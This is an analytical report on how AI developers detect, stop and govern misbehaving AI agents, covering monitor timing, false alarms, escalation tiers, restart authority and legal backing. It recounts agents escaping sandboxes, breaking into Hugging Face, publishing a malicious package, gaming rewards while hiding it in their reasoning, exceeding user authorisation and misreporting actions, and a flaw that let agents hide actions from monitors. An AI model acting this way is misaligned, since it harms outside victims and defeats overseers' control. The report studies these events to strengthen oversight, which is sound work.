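Whether these times are short enough depends on the harm. To test its new monitors, OpenAI replayed the recorded behaviour from the Hugging Face incident. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped from their sandbox, and more than 30 hours before they had broken into Hugging Face. The following sum adds the time taken by the rest of the current procedure.

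*30 minutes (alert) + 30 minutes (decision) + 35 seconds (stop) = about 61 minutes*

That leaves more than 29 hours to spare. Even if staff had taken five hours and 34 minutes to act, as they did on 19 July, they would have stopped the agents about six hours after the escape. Preventing this harm therefore depended far more on a working alarm than on a fast decision.

OpenAI ran the replay itself, on an incident it had already studied closely, and nobody outside the company has published a check of the result. The figures also depend on the starting point. In OpenAI's timeline, the agents were back on the internet at 00:06 on 8 July, 76 hours before the first leak from Hugging Face. A lead of "more than 30 hours" suggests that the company counted from a later escape, probably on 9 July, when agents took control of the virtual machine that contained their sandbox.

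If so, the alarm might have come too late for another organisation. At 08:30 on 9 July, agents ran commands in an application that it kept on Modal, a cloud computing service. A developer that judges its response only by the attack on the most famous victim can overlook smaller victims that the agents reached earlier.

The 19 July attack by agents on OpenAI's own research systems is a closer test of the 30-minute rule. The alert came at 12:03. If the page had taken 15 minutes, the decision 30 minutes and the stop 35 seconds, the agents would have lost access to their model by 12:49, almost two hours before they read the company's stored secrets.

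However, the rule cannot prevent a single quick act. At 04:35 on 11 July, agents uploaded a specially built dataset to Hugging Face, and three minutes later the company's server had returned confidential settings. By 05:04 its passwords were on the agents' message board. A response triggered by the upload would have arrived after all of this, but it could still have stopped what followed, because the agents needed much more output from the model to turn those passwords into control of whole groups of machines.

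### Where half an hour is too long

Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI that was public for about an hour and was installed by 15 systems. If Anthropic had been using OpenAI's procedure and had taken the full time allowed, it would have stopped the model after 61 minutes, by which time PyPI had already removed the package.

If everything had gone as fast as the first part of the September response, with an alarm after 12 minutes, a person investigating three minutes later and an immediate stop, the model would have stopped after about 16 minutes. Nobody has published the times of the 15 installations, but if there was one every four minutes, four systems would already have had the package.

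Someone also had to ask PyPI to remove the package, because stopping the model would not have withdrawn it. If the removal took another 15 minutes, about eight systems would have installed the package.

Acts like this have to be checked before they happen. Codex, OpenAI's coding product, has an "auto-review" mode in which a second model examines any command that needs special permission before the command runs, and either blocks it or asks the user. In early experiments, OpenAI found that this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each sample it tested from the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI did not use auto-review in the July tests.

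Reviewing every action before it happens would slow agents down a great deal, and most actions do no harm. Prior review is better suited to actions that are hard to undo, such as publishing a package, using a newly found password or sending data externally. The developer can leave reversible actions to the slower monitors, since a delay is acceptable when the action can be undone.

### False alarms and the cost of stopping

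Monitoring at this scale produces false alarms even if the monitors are very accurate. The table uses invented figures for a hypothetical developer that runs 200,000 agent tasks a day, all harmless, and filters its alarms in stages as OpenAI does.

| Stage | Share it passes on | Harmless tasks left each day |
|---|---|---|
| A cheap first screen | 5% | 10,000 |
| An AI reviewer | 2% | 200 |
| An AI investigator | 10% | 20, each of which pages staff |
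| Staff on duty | 10% that they cannot clear within 30 minutes | 2, which the rule stops |

Staff get a page every 72 minutes, day and night, although only one harmless task in 100,000 ends in a stop. A less careful investigator that passed half its cases to staff would page them 100 times a day, or about once every 14 minutes. Each new page would then arrive before the half-hour for the previous one had run out, and the rule would stop ten tasks a day.

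The computing time lost to those stops depends on how much work each one interrupts. Ending one agent's task wastes only a little, but if each stop halts an entire training run for three hours, two stops a day leave the run idle a quarter of the time. Managers would then reasonably press for a higher threshold.

False alarms also change how staff respond. If a real incident happens once in 100 days, they see 2,000 false pages for every genuine one. A responder who dismissed every page unread would be right 99.95 per cent of the time, but would let the real incident continue. The rule requires staff to show that an alarm is false, but with so many false pages they would soon assume that it is.

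Making every filter stricter would also discard more real alarms. If each of the three automatic stages passes on 95 per cent of genuine incidents, only 86 per cent reach a person. To catch some of what its first screen misses, OpenAI sends a random 5 per cent of the activity that the screen does not flag for further review. Frontier training runs and internal use of Codex skip the first screen and go straight to the AI reviewer.

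Published figures suggest that the number of alerts can be manageable in ordinary work. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of its employees' coding sessions with AI agents over five months. About 1,000 sessions led to alerts of moderate severity, or around seven a day, and many of those came from deliberate tests. None reached the highest level, so a rule that stopped work only at that level would not have interrupted any of the sessions.

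Monitoring is easier when agents write code for employees than when they take part in a cybersecurity test, where attacking is the task and normal behaviour looks much more like an incident. The monitor needs information about what the test allows, such as which machines the agents may attack. Otherwise, staff will have to choose between constant alarms and a threshold so high that it catches nothing.

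Stopping by default is therefore easiest to sustain if it is limited to serious alarms and to the smallest unit that contains the problem. Control Room only partly allows this, because it stops whole jobs, and one job can be an entire training experiment. In August OpenAI was also developing tools to stop work by type of agent or type of evaluation. These help when a problem is spread across many jobs, but not when it is confined to one agent in a large job.

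### Actions short of shutdown

In *Deployment corrections* (2023), O'Brien, Ee and Williams described options between doing nothing and shutting everything down for a developer whose model turned out to be dangerous after release. The developer could block certain users, limit how often anyone could use the model, remove or filter particular abilities, or forbid particular uses. Taking the model off the market was the last resort. They also urged developers to keep control over access to their models and to agree with customers beforehand that they could impose such restrictions.

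Most of those measures apply to a model's users. They do little against an agent attacking its developer's own network, because there is no customer to block. Later work focused more on loss of control. A 2025 RAND report on emergency preparedness covered detection, escalation and containment, as well as what governments and companies would have to do. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the safety organisation Apollo Research, graded events by how severe and how lasting they were. It also recommended limiting in advance where a system is used, which tools it has and what it may do with them.

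A plan should assess how long an event lasts separately from how severe it is. An agent that reads a file it should not have seen may cause a serious breach that is over in a second. An agent that creates a hidden account may have done no damage yet, but the account makes the present incident harder to end and the next one easier to cause.

OpenAI plans to set severity thresholds for reinforcement learning that determine whether it contains a problem immediately, corrects it during the training run, or corrects it before the next one. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, the number of flags over the course of training helps staff decide whether to continue or modify a run. When a model is gradually learning to cheat, this kind of review is more useful than waking an engineer.

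OpenAI describes a milder measure for customers as part of making models that work for long periods safer. In one system for such agents, a monitor can pause a single session and prompt the user to review it, and the user can continue if it was a false alarm. But in outside deployments the monitoring does not routinely refer cases to OpenAI's staff, so the decision is left to the customer, who may be away from the screen or may want the agent to do exactly what triggered the pause.

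The following ladder illustrates what a plan for a developer's internal work could look like. No company has adopted it.

| Tier | Trigger | Action | Authority | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Watch | An agent repeatedly tries blocked connections, or leaves messages for other agents where none should be | Save the records, tell security and alignment staff, remove tools the task does not need | The monitor, or any employee | The work continues; someone on duty writes down an explanation the same day |
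| 2. Stop the job | An agent obtains access that nobody gave it, or staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false | Stop the job, freeze its machines, cancel its passwords | The engineer on duty; automatic if nobody clears the alarm in time | Staff have found the cause and closed the access, and someone outside the research team agrees |
| 3. Stop the model | An agent reaches the internet from a closed environment, or several jobs show tier 2 behaviour | Stop every job that uses the model or its descendants, search for copies, lock the weights | The incident commander; the monitor may order the first pause | Staff can explain both the gap and the model's behaviour, and a team of testers has failed to repeat the escape |
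| 4. Stop the whole class of work | An agent enters an outside system, or a copy of the weights leaves the company | Stop similar work on all models, cut outgoing connections, call the organisations affected | The incident commander, without waiting for executives | Those affected know what happened, stolen credentials no longer work, and senior leaders approve after an outside check |

Staff can see the triggers in network and access records. The triggers do not depend on an agent's written reasoning, because OpenAI has seen agents keep exploiting their rewards while hiding this in their reasoning. Like a reactor crew's symptom-based procedures, the triggers also let staff act before anyone has classified the event.

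On this ladder, the administrator accounts that agents created on 26 June would have triggered at least a tier 2 response, if anyone had been checking the access records. The single question sent to an outside chatbot on 20 September would have triggered a stop of every job using that model.

A model that can send a question through a gap can send other things through it too, and nobody knew at first how large the gap was, so that last result is less excessive than it may look. If staff find after an hour's pause that one job had a wrong setting, they have lost only that hour. The argument is weaker for a developer whose closed environments leak every week, because it would be stopping constantly and would need to repair the environments before the ladder could work.

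### What remains after a stop

A paused training run is close to a safe state. The developer saves checkpoints during training and can resume from one later, losing some time and computing power. An evaluation is even easier to stop, since staff can run it again.

Choosing which checkpoint to resume from is harder. OpenAI keeps flagged behaviour in the training data with its reward unchanged, so the model may already have learned from the escape before the stop. If staff close the gap that allowed the escape but resume from the latest checkpoint, the model keeps whatever it learned. They may have to go back to a checkpoint saved before the behaviour began, then check that the behaviour does not return. The longer it went unnoticed, the more training they lose.

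A broad pause also halts useful work, including safety research. After July, OpenAI gave safety and alignment research priority when moving jobs into its more secure environments. A plan can set such priorities in advance, so that the people who need to study the failure don't have to wait behind everyone else.

The agents' effects on other computers can outlast any pause. At Hugging Face they had installed a script that looked for new commands every five seconds. If OpenAI had paused the agents, the script would have had no new commands, but it would have kept checking until someone at Hugging Face removed it. On 9 July the agents also obtained access tokens for OpenAI's package server that were valid for a year. Ten days later, agents in another test opened some of OpenAI's internal systems to traffic from the internet. Someone had to find and reverse each of these separately.

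Responders therefore need a list of what the agents accessed or changed, as well as a way to stop them. Staff have to compile the list from records that the agents could not alter, and have to start while the agents are still being stopped. If the agents found another company's passwords, only that company can cancel the passwords, so containment includes calling it.

The model also still exists. OpenAI moved the checkpoints of its research model into restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began to change their encryption keys. Deleting everything would have been more final, but would have destroyed the best evidence of why the model behaved as it did. The safety of the remaining checkpoints depends on who can open the storage.

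Switching off a model that customers use can itself cause harm. OpenAI has left these models outside Control Room, and its systems for customers are more centralised and already have their own means of withdrawing a model. An incident in July 2025 shows one reason to keep customers' models separate from Control Room. A faulty change to a cluster that mainly controlled low-priority work also affected some services for customers. According to OpenAI, one model was less reliable for about 20 minutes, and searches in ChatGPT failed much more often for about 35. The company then added safeguards to stop that cluster from managing customer services. If customers' models had depended on a similar service that failed closed, the same kind of mistake could have cut them off completely.

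Such an interruption is a nuisance for a business that uses a model to draft advertisements, but losing a model without warning could put lives at risk if a company relies on it to direct ambulances. For that company, the safe state may be an older model, a version without access to tools, or a person dispatching by telephone. The developer can often provide the first two, but it has to test them and keep them ready, and the customer has to arrange the third. If they have done this beforehand, the developer can withdraw a dangerous model without first finding out who depends on it.

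## Who can order a stop at an AI developer, and will the order hold?

OpenAI can now cut off a research job within 35 seconds of an order, but somebody has to give the order, and somebody more senior may cancel it. At Fukushima, a company executive phoned the plant's superintendent and told him to stop pumping seawater. A developer's duty engineer could get a similar call from a manager who wants a training run restarted.

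### Recommending, stopping and restarting

The powers to recommend, order and lift a stop may belong to different people. The table shows how OpenAI divides them.

| At OpenAI | Recommend | Stop | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff whom an alarm pages | Yes | The experiment in question, at once | OpenAI was still settling this in August 2026 |
| Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff | Yes, on safeguards | Leaders decide | Leaders decide |
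| Chief executive and other leaders | They receive the advice | Any work or release | Yes |
| The board's Safety and Security Committee | Yes | It can hold up a release | It can ask for safeguards first |

The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?* describes the board committee as a four-person panel with the authority to halt releases. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, made a weaker claim in the same report, saying the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". He would not say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential.

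The committee has some independence from the chief executive, Sam Altman, who left it in 2024. In 2025 California and Delaware made Kolter's oversight part of the agreements that let OpenAI change its business structure. Kolter sits on the board of the non-profit foundation that controls the company and may attend the company's board meetings as an observer, so his access to information doesn't depend on an invitation from Altman.

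But the 2026 incidents happened during training and testing, before any release decision. When the OpenAI Foundation announced that the safety researcher Paul Christiano would join the committee, it described a remit covering safety and security across all of OpenAI, which includes training. Still, four board members cannot reasonably decide at three in the morning whether to end a run. Their oversight is more useful for checking afterwards who decided and why.

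Outsiders know less about the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI did not name the group's members when it updated the Preparedness Framework in 2025, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. A company may have good reasons to keep junior engineers' names private, but the case for privacy is weaker for senior staff whose advice decides which safeguards a model needs. Without their names, outsiders can't tell whether they also have a release date to meet.

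At Anthropic, under the policy in force until February 2026, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the main decisions on training and release. The board approved changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and can choose a majority of its directors. The trust can change who sits on the board, and the board can replace a chief executive, but both steps are too slow to stop an agent that is using a stolen password. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework has internal councils approve response plans, an arrangement that also suits planning better than an emergency.

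The power to restart gets the least attention, although it can undo all the others. This happened at Anthropic with some of its training environments, the sets of tasks it uses to train models by reinforcement. Automated monitors flagged some environments as faulty, but human reviewers, who could not order a stop at that scale, were able to prevent one by dismissing the flags as false alarms. Anthropic acknowledged in August that, as a result, the environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

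The company had a stricter rule for restarting in April 2026, when it froze all changes to these environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments, and staff had to recertify each one they repaired before it could enter another training run. OpenAI withdrew internal access to a model built for long tasks after it behaved in ways that no earlier test had caught. Staff turned those failures into new tests and added monitoring before restoring limited access, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). In both cases people had to produce something new before work could resume, which is harder to approve without scrutiny than a form saying that the problem is over.

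### What OpenAI had not settled

In its August report on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI promised to clarify who makes decisions when a model misbehaves, including whether to pause or end the activity, isolate systems, tell affected outsiders, and approve the return to normal. The company was also working out which behaviour staff must escalate, such as attempts to get round a boundary or unauthorised co-ordination between agents, and how to respond to each level of severity.

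OpenAI had an incident response plan before July, but the plan's most important decisions had no clear owners. These gaps match mistakes OpenAI had already made, such as letting the test continue on 27 June and restarting the agents on 7 July. OpenAI now intends to specify which teams must join a response, so that security staff do not have to recognise an alignment problem on their own.

The slow stop on 20 September came less than four weeks after the report. Doubt about who could end the run would explain the delay, but so would a slow investigation or a responder who had the authority and hesitated to use it.

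### Compared with a warship and a reactor

The carrier's deck crew and the reactor's operators have support that an AI developer's duty engineer mostly lacks.

| | Warship | American nuclear plant | AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | The captain answers personally for the ship's safety | Operators must shut down an unsafe reactor | The company must follow its own published framework |
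| Licensing of individuals | The navy trains and qualifies its watch officers | The NRC examines and licenses each operator | None |
| Protection for a good-faith stop | Strong by custom on the flight deck | Federal law bars retaliation for raising safety concerns | California protects some staff who report dangers |
| Outside inspector | Mostly other parts of the navy | NRC inspectors based at the plant | Reviewers whom the company invites |
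| Who pays for stopping | The navy | The plant's owner | The developer, while its rivals keep training |

A reactor operator whose manager objects to a shutdown can reply that the decision is legally the operator's to make. At an AI developer, the duty under California's law falls on the company. According to OpenAI's governance framework, that company is OpenAI OpCo LLC, and OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for compliance with the European code. These company duties give little help to an engineer who wants to stop a run when a director wants it to continue.

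The operator's licence strengthens this position. The NRC grants it after an examination, and a utility that dislikes a cautious operator cannot replace them at the controls with someone unlicensed. It would be premature for AI developers to copy this in full, because an examination written this year might test the wrong skills by next year. They could start by letting only people who have completed a containment drill go on call, and by recording who those people are.

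California's law protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they tell people about a danger. An engineer who halts an expensive run on a mistaken suspicion hasn't reported anything, so she has to rely on her employer's goodwill.

The NRC can also act when a plant's own chain of command has failed. In March 1987 it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty, and the plant stayed shut for about two years. The operators would not have reported themselves, and their shift supervisors had tolerated the sleeping. METR and Redwood Research have examined OpenAI's incidents carefully, but neither could have ordered a shutdown.

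The cost of stopping matters most when rivals do not share it. All American reactors are subject to the same shutdown rules, so obeying them does not put one owner at a disadvantage to another. For an AI developer, the cost of stopping can easily exceed its own share of the expected damage from carrying on. Suppose stopping a project costs a developer $100 million, and carrying on has a 1 per cent chance of causing $50 billion of damage. The expected damage is $500 million, so society would want the developer to stop. But if the developer would have to pay for only a tenth of the damage, its expected loss is $50 million, and it saves money by carrying on. It would have to pay for a fifth of the damage before carrying on cost it as much as stopping.

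The figures are invented, but developers do bear real costs. Experts told Fortune that the computing power for investigating the Hugging Face attack had probably cost OpenAI between $4 million and $15 million, a small sum for such a company. Delay is the larger burden, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public when they had to weigh that burden, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

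### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Whoever can write a company's rules can usually repeal them, as critics of voluntary safety plans have long argued. Anthropic gave these critics a strong example in February 2026. It had promised to pause training if its models' abilities outran its capacity to control them, but it withdrew the promise in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

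Anthropic justified the change by arguing that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others went ahead without strong ones, the world could end up less safe, because the least careful companies would set the pace. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommends that Anthropic reverse the change and "restore credibility of commitments".

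The argument about competition is strong when a pause would last many months, because a careful developer that falls far behind loses customers, researchers and influence over everyone else's rules. It is much weaker when a developer stops for an afternoon to check whether an agent has left its sandbox, since no rival would overtake it in that time. The old pledge covered long pauses, so we can infer little from its removal about whether Anthropic would stop a single run.

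Every developer can apply this reasoning to every other, so if all of them accept it, nobody pauses, even when each would prefer that everyone did. Anthropic seems to recognise this. In August it wrote that the world would benefit from a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" as soon as possible. The word "lawful" matters because competitors who privately agree to slow down may break competition law, so a government would probably have to take part.

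How easily a rule can be repealed also depends on how much time people have. Rewriting a company policy takes weeks of drafting and the board's approval, and outsiders notice. Neither a duty engineer nor her manager can do it during an incident. A rule that executives can change next month can therefore still determine what staff do tonight, as long as the executives cannot also suspend it with a telephone call. Anthropic's pledge offered much less protection in the situation it was written for, because a company that reaches a dangerous threshold over several months has time to reconsider the threshold.

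### Did the pauses of 2026 follow a plan?

The best counterevidence comes from OpenAI, which had made no promise like Anthropic's but paused training in August and again in September of the same year, and then shelved a finished model.

The August pause partly followed a published rule. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards at the Critical level even during development. On 7 August the company concluded that Astra might be at that level for cyberattacks. It then kept many Astra jobs paused until staff could move them into more secure environments, which is roughly what the rule called for.

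No published rule required OpenAI's other measures, which it decided on at the time. They included a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. If the two weeks were over by 18 August, when OpenAI announced the pause, it had begun by 4 August, before the finding about Astra. Altman described the pause as a matter of judgement. Axios quotes him as saying that the company had always said it would act "if we felt" that abilities were outstripping safety. OpenAI said it needed an approach that went beyond its current framework.

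The half-hour rule that OpenAI had set in advance covered the first step in September, but it worked badly because staff missed its limit. Leaders then went far beyond the rule and improvised a pause on almost everything, which took effect promptly once they had decided on it.

The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to classify. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October, but in tests it went beyond what users had authorised and did not always report accurately what it had done. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The word "bar" implies a standard set beforehand, but keeping within a user's instructions is not one of the Preparedness Framework's categories. Staff may have had a firm internal limit, or they may have judged the results as they came in.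 According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Jain also described a trade-off, so OpenAI could decide differently next time.

Anthropic also paused training, though without the pledge. In February, the month it dropped the pledge, it discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview after the model had begun to game its rewards. Nolan (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic's pause of riskier training after the July incidents made it the second leading developer to disclose such a step. On 14 August Anthropic had said that its most capable models needed no pause as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page risk report, and commentators contrasted it with the more cautious OpenAI. The later disclosure showed that Anthropic had in fact stopped some of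 the same kind of work and had judged a wider halt unnecessary.

These cases count against the claim that a company will stop only if something forces it to, but they are weaker evidence about the next emergency. OpenAI acted after a public embarrassment, with officials and journalists watching, and its September pause lasted 11 days. When it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it already had GPT-6 Astra to sell. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* observed in August that neither company was stopping altogether. A harder test would be a stop that lasts months, makes a company lose its lead and concerns a danger nobody outside has noticed. Anthropic gave up the promise that covered such a case, and OpenAI did not face one in August or September.

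### Contractors and outside testers

A developer's order to stop has to pass through more people when another company runs the test. Irregular built the environments in which Claude models attacked real organisations, and it also tested OpenAI's models. A mistake by one contractor can therefore affect several developers, none of which can see the others' tests.

The model normally runs on the developer's servers, so the developer can stop its output without touching the contractor's machines. The contractor can cut the network or shut down the environment. But the contractor knows which addresses the model is allowed to reach, while the developer knows more about how the model tends to behave. Unless they agree beforehand who watches and who acts, each may assume the other is dealing with the problem, as the managers of the platforms around Piper Alpha did while oil from their platforms fed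 the fire there.

Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to certain practices. By default the test should have no internet access, and staff should check this before every evaluation. Testers should first have the model try to escape the test environment, under close supervision. They should also confirm that the tasks can be solved, since a model facing an impossible task is more likely to try to escape. During the test, a monitor given the permitted targets should end the test and alert a person if the model goes outside them.

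That is a workable trigger and action, and it does not require a call to Anthropic first. A contractor that works for several developers should also have to tell all of them immediately when an environment turns out to be faulty. In July Irregular took two days to tell OpenAI, and a contract could set the limit at an hour. A small testing company that depends on a few large customers may hesitate to stop their work or to report one customer's trouble to another, so the contract should say that it will be paid for a test it stops in good faith.

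On 4 August the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. Sealing the sandbox doesn't help in such a test, so the only protection is a person or system that can end the test when the model leaves its assigned targets.

### Orders from governments

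In June 2026 Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5, one of its customer models, because of a US government directive. A government can therefore get a developer to switch off a product. Customers were using the model again by the end of August, so the suspension was reversible.

The order was easy to direct because officials knew the model's name, and the developer or its partners controlled the servers it ran on. But officials may not know that an unreleased model exists. When OpenAI decided in August to delay Astra, a White House official told Axios that the company had informed the administration "voluntarily". A government that relies on voluntary disclosure can't order a stop when a developer doesn't tell it about a model.

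California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down fully, even during training, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024. SB 53, which California passed the next year, has no such requirement. In Britain, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill of November 2025 proposed to let ministers direct certain organisations, including large data centres, to act against threats to national security. In the European Union, the Commission may ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and since August 2026 it can fine developers that refuse. The European power is the most specific to AI, but it covers models on the market and would be awkward to use against a test in California.

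Opponents of emergency powers worry that an official who can shut down a model in an hour might use the power against a company that had criticised the government, or might act on a rumour and cut off hospitals and businesses. A law can reduce this danger by limiting the first order to a few days and requiring a judge to approve any extension. Officials would also need engineers who understand what they are stopping. A government would usually be slower to act than the company, because somebody has to tell it about the danger first, so an emergency power is best suited to cases where a developer knows about a danger and refuses to act.

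No government can order a stop in another country. In September 2026 the United States announced that it and China would set up a channel for AI incidents. It can't be used to halt a model, but it could keep a mistake from turning into a confrontation. If the victim of the July attack had been a Chinese bank or an American power company, its government might have suspected the other state. A quick call could correct that suspicion, which was also the purpose of the hotline set up between Washington and Moscow after the Cuban missile crisis. But the caller would have to know what had happened, and OpenAI was slow to recognise its own agents.

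### Weights that nobody can recall

None of these orders can end the use of a model whose weights are already public. The developer can take down its download page, websites such as Hugging Face can remove their copies, and cloud companies can refuse to run the model. But anyone who has downloaded it can keep using it on their own machines, alter it and pass it on.

A stop order can work on an open-weight model only before the weights are published. To allow more time, a developer can first offer the model through its own servers for some months, where it can still withdraw access, and publish the weights only if no serious problems appear. Defenders of open models reply that publication lets outsiders study a model and keeps it available when a company or government wants to cut off access. Hugging Face benefited from this availability when it used an open-weight model to investigate the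 attack on its own systems. But the same availability would defeat a recall, so whoever approves publication should assume the decision is permanent, and approval should require more than one signature.

### Ways to make an order bind

A law could require a developer to stop a model when a stated event occurs, and could make a named officer responsible. That would give staff the legal backing that reactor operators have. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* asks for part of this, calling for changes to California's SB 53 that would require developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and testing. Competitors have reason to be suspicious of the proposal because it would mostly oblige them to do what OpenAI already does, but the public has no reason to object on that ground.

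A weak penalty is as serious a problem as a badly defined trigger or a law that no longer fits the technology, which are the usual complaints about legislation. The maximum fine for one violation of SB 53 is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue, and a company could lose more than that by delaying a model for a day. Courts also act after the event, so the threat of a fine has to influence executives well before an incident.

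Outside auditors can check whether a company did what its plan required, which makes it harder for the company to ignore the plan quietly. But they depend on the company for access and cannot make it fix the problems they find. In a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them it had repaired all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI had resumed training three weeks before they published their review. An auditor would have much more influence if the company needed its agreement to restart than if it only reported afterwards.

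Evaluators who work inside a company every day would see more than a visiting auditor. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to hosting such evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Like the NRC's resident inspectors, they may come to see things as the staff do after working alongside them for years. The NRC limits this risk by reassigning its inspectors after several years. The companies' evaluators also have no regulator to back them. If one sees a dangerous run at night and the duty engineer will not end it, she needs to know whom she may call and whether she may tell anyone outside the company.

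A developer could easily adopt the flight deck's custom now by stating that nobody will be punished for stopping work in good faith, even if the halt was a mistake. But careers suffer in ways no rule can forbid, such as when a promotion goes to somebody else. Many employees also own shares in the company, so a delay before a stock market listing affects them directly. Protection also does not correct honest mistakes. The reviewers at Anthropic who dismissed valid flags seem to have done so because they believed the alarms were false, not because they feared punishment.

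An automatic stop doesn't depend on someone having the courage to order it, or deciding at night whether the evidence justifies it. Anthropic now monitors its cybersecurity tests with a classifier, a small model that sorts behaviour into categories. If a model tries to break out of the test environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. But a model in training might learn to avoid triggering the classifier, so Anthropic had to modify the version it uses in training to avoid rewarding evasion.

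Executives can also waive an automatic stop, by raising its threshold or switching it off after too many false alarms. But they would have to do so deliberately, and the change would leave a record. A developer can make such changes harder by requiring a second person from outside the research team to approve them, and by telling the board committee and the embedded evaluators about any change the same day.
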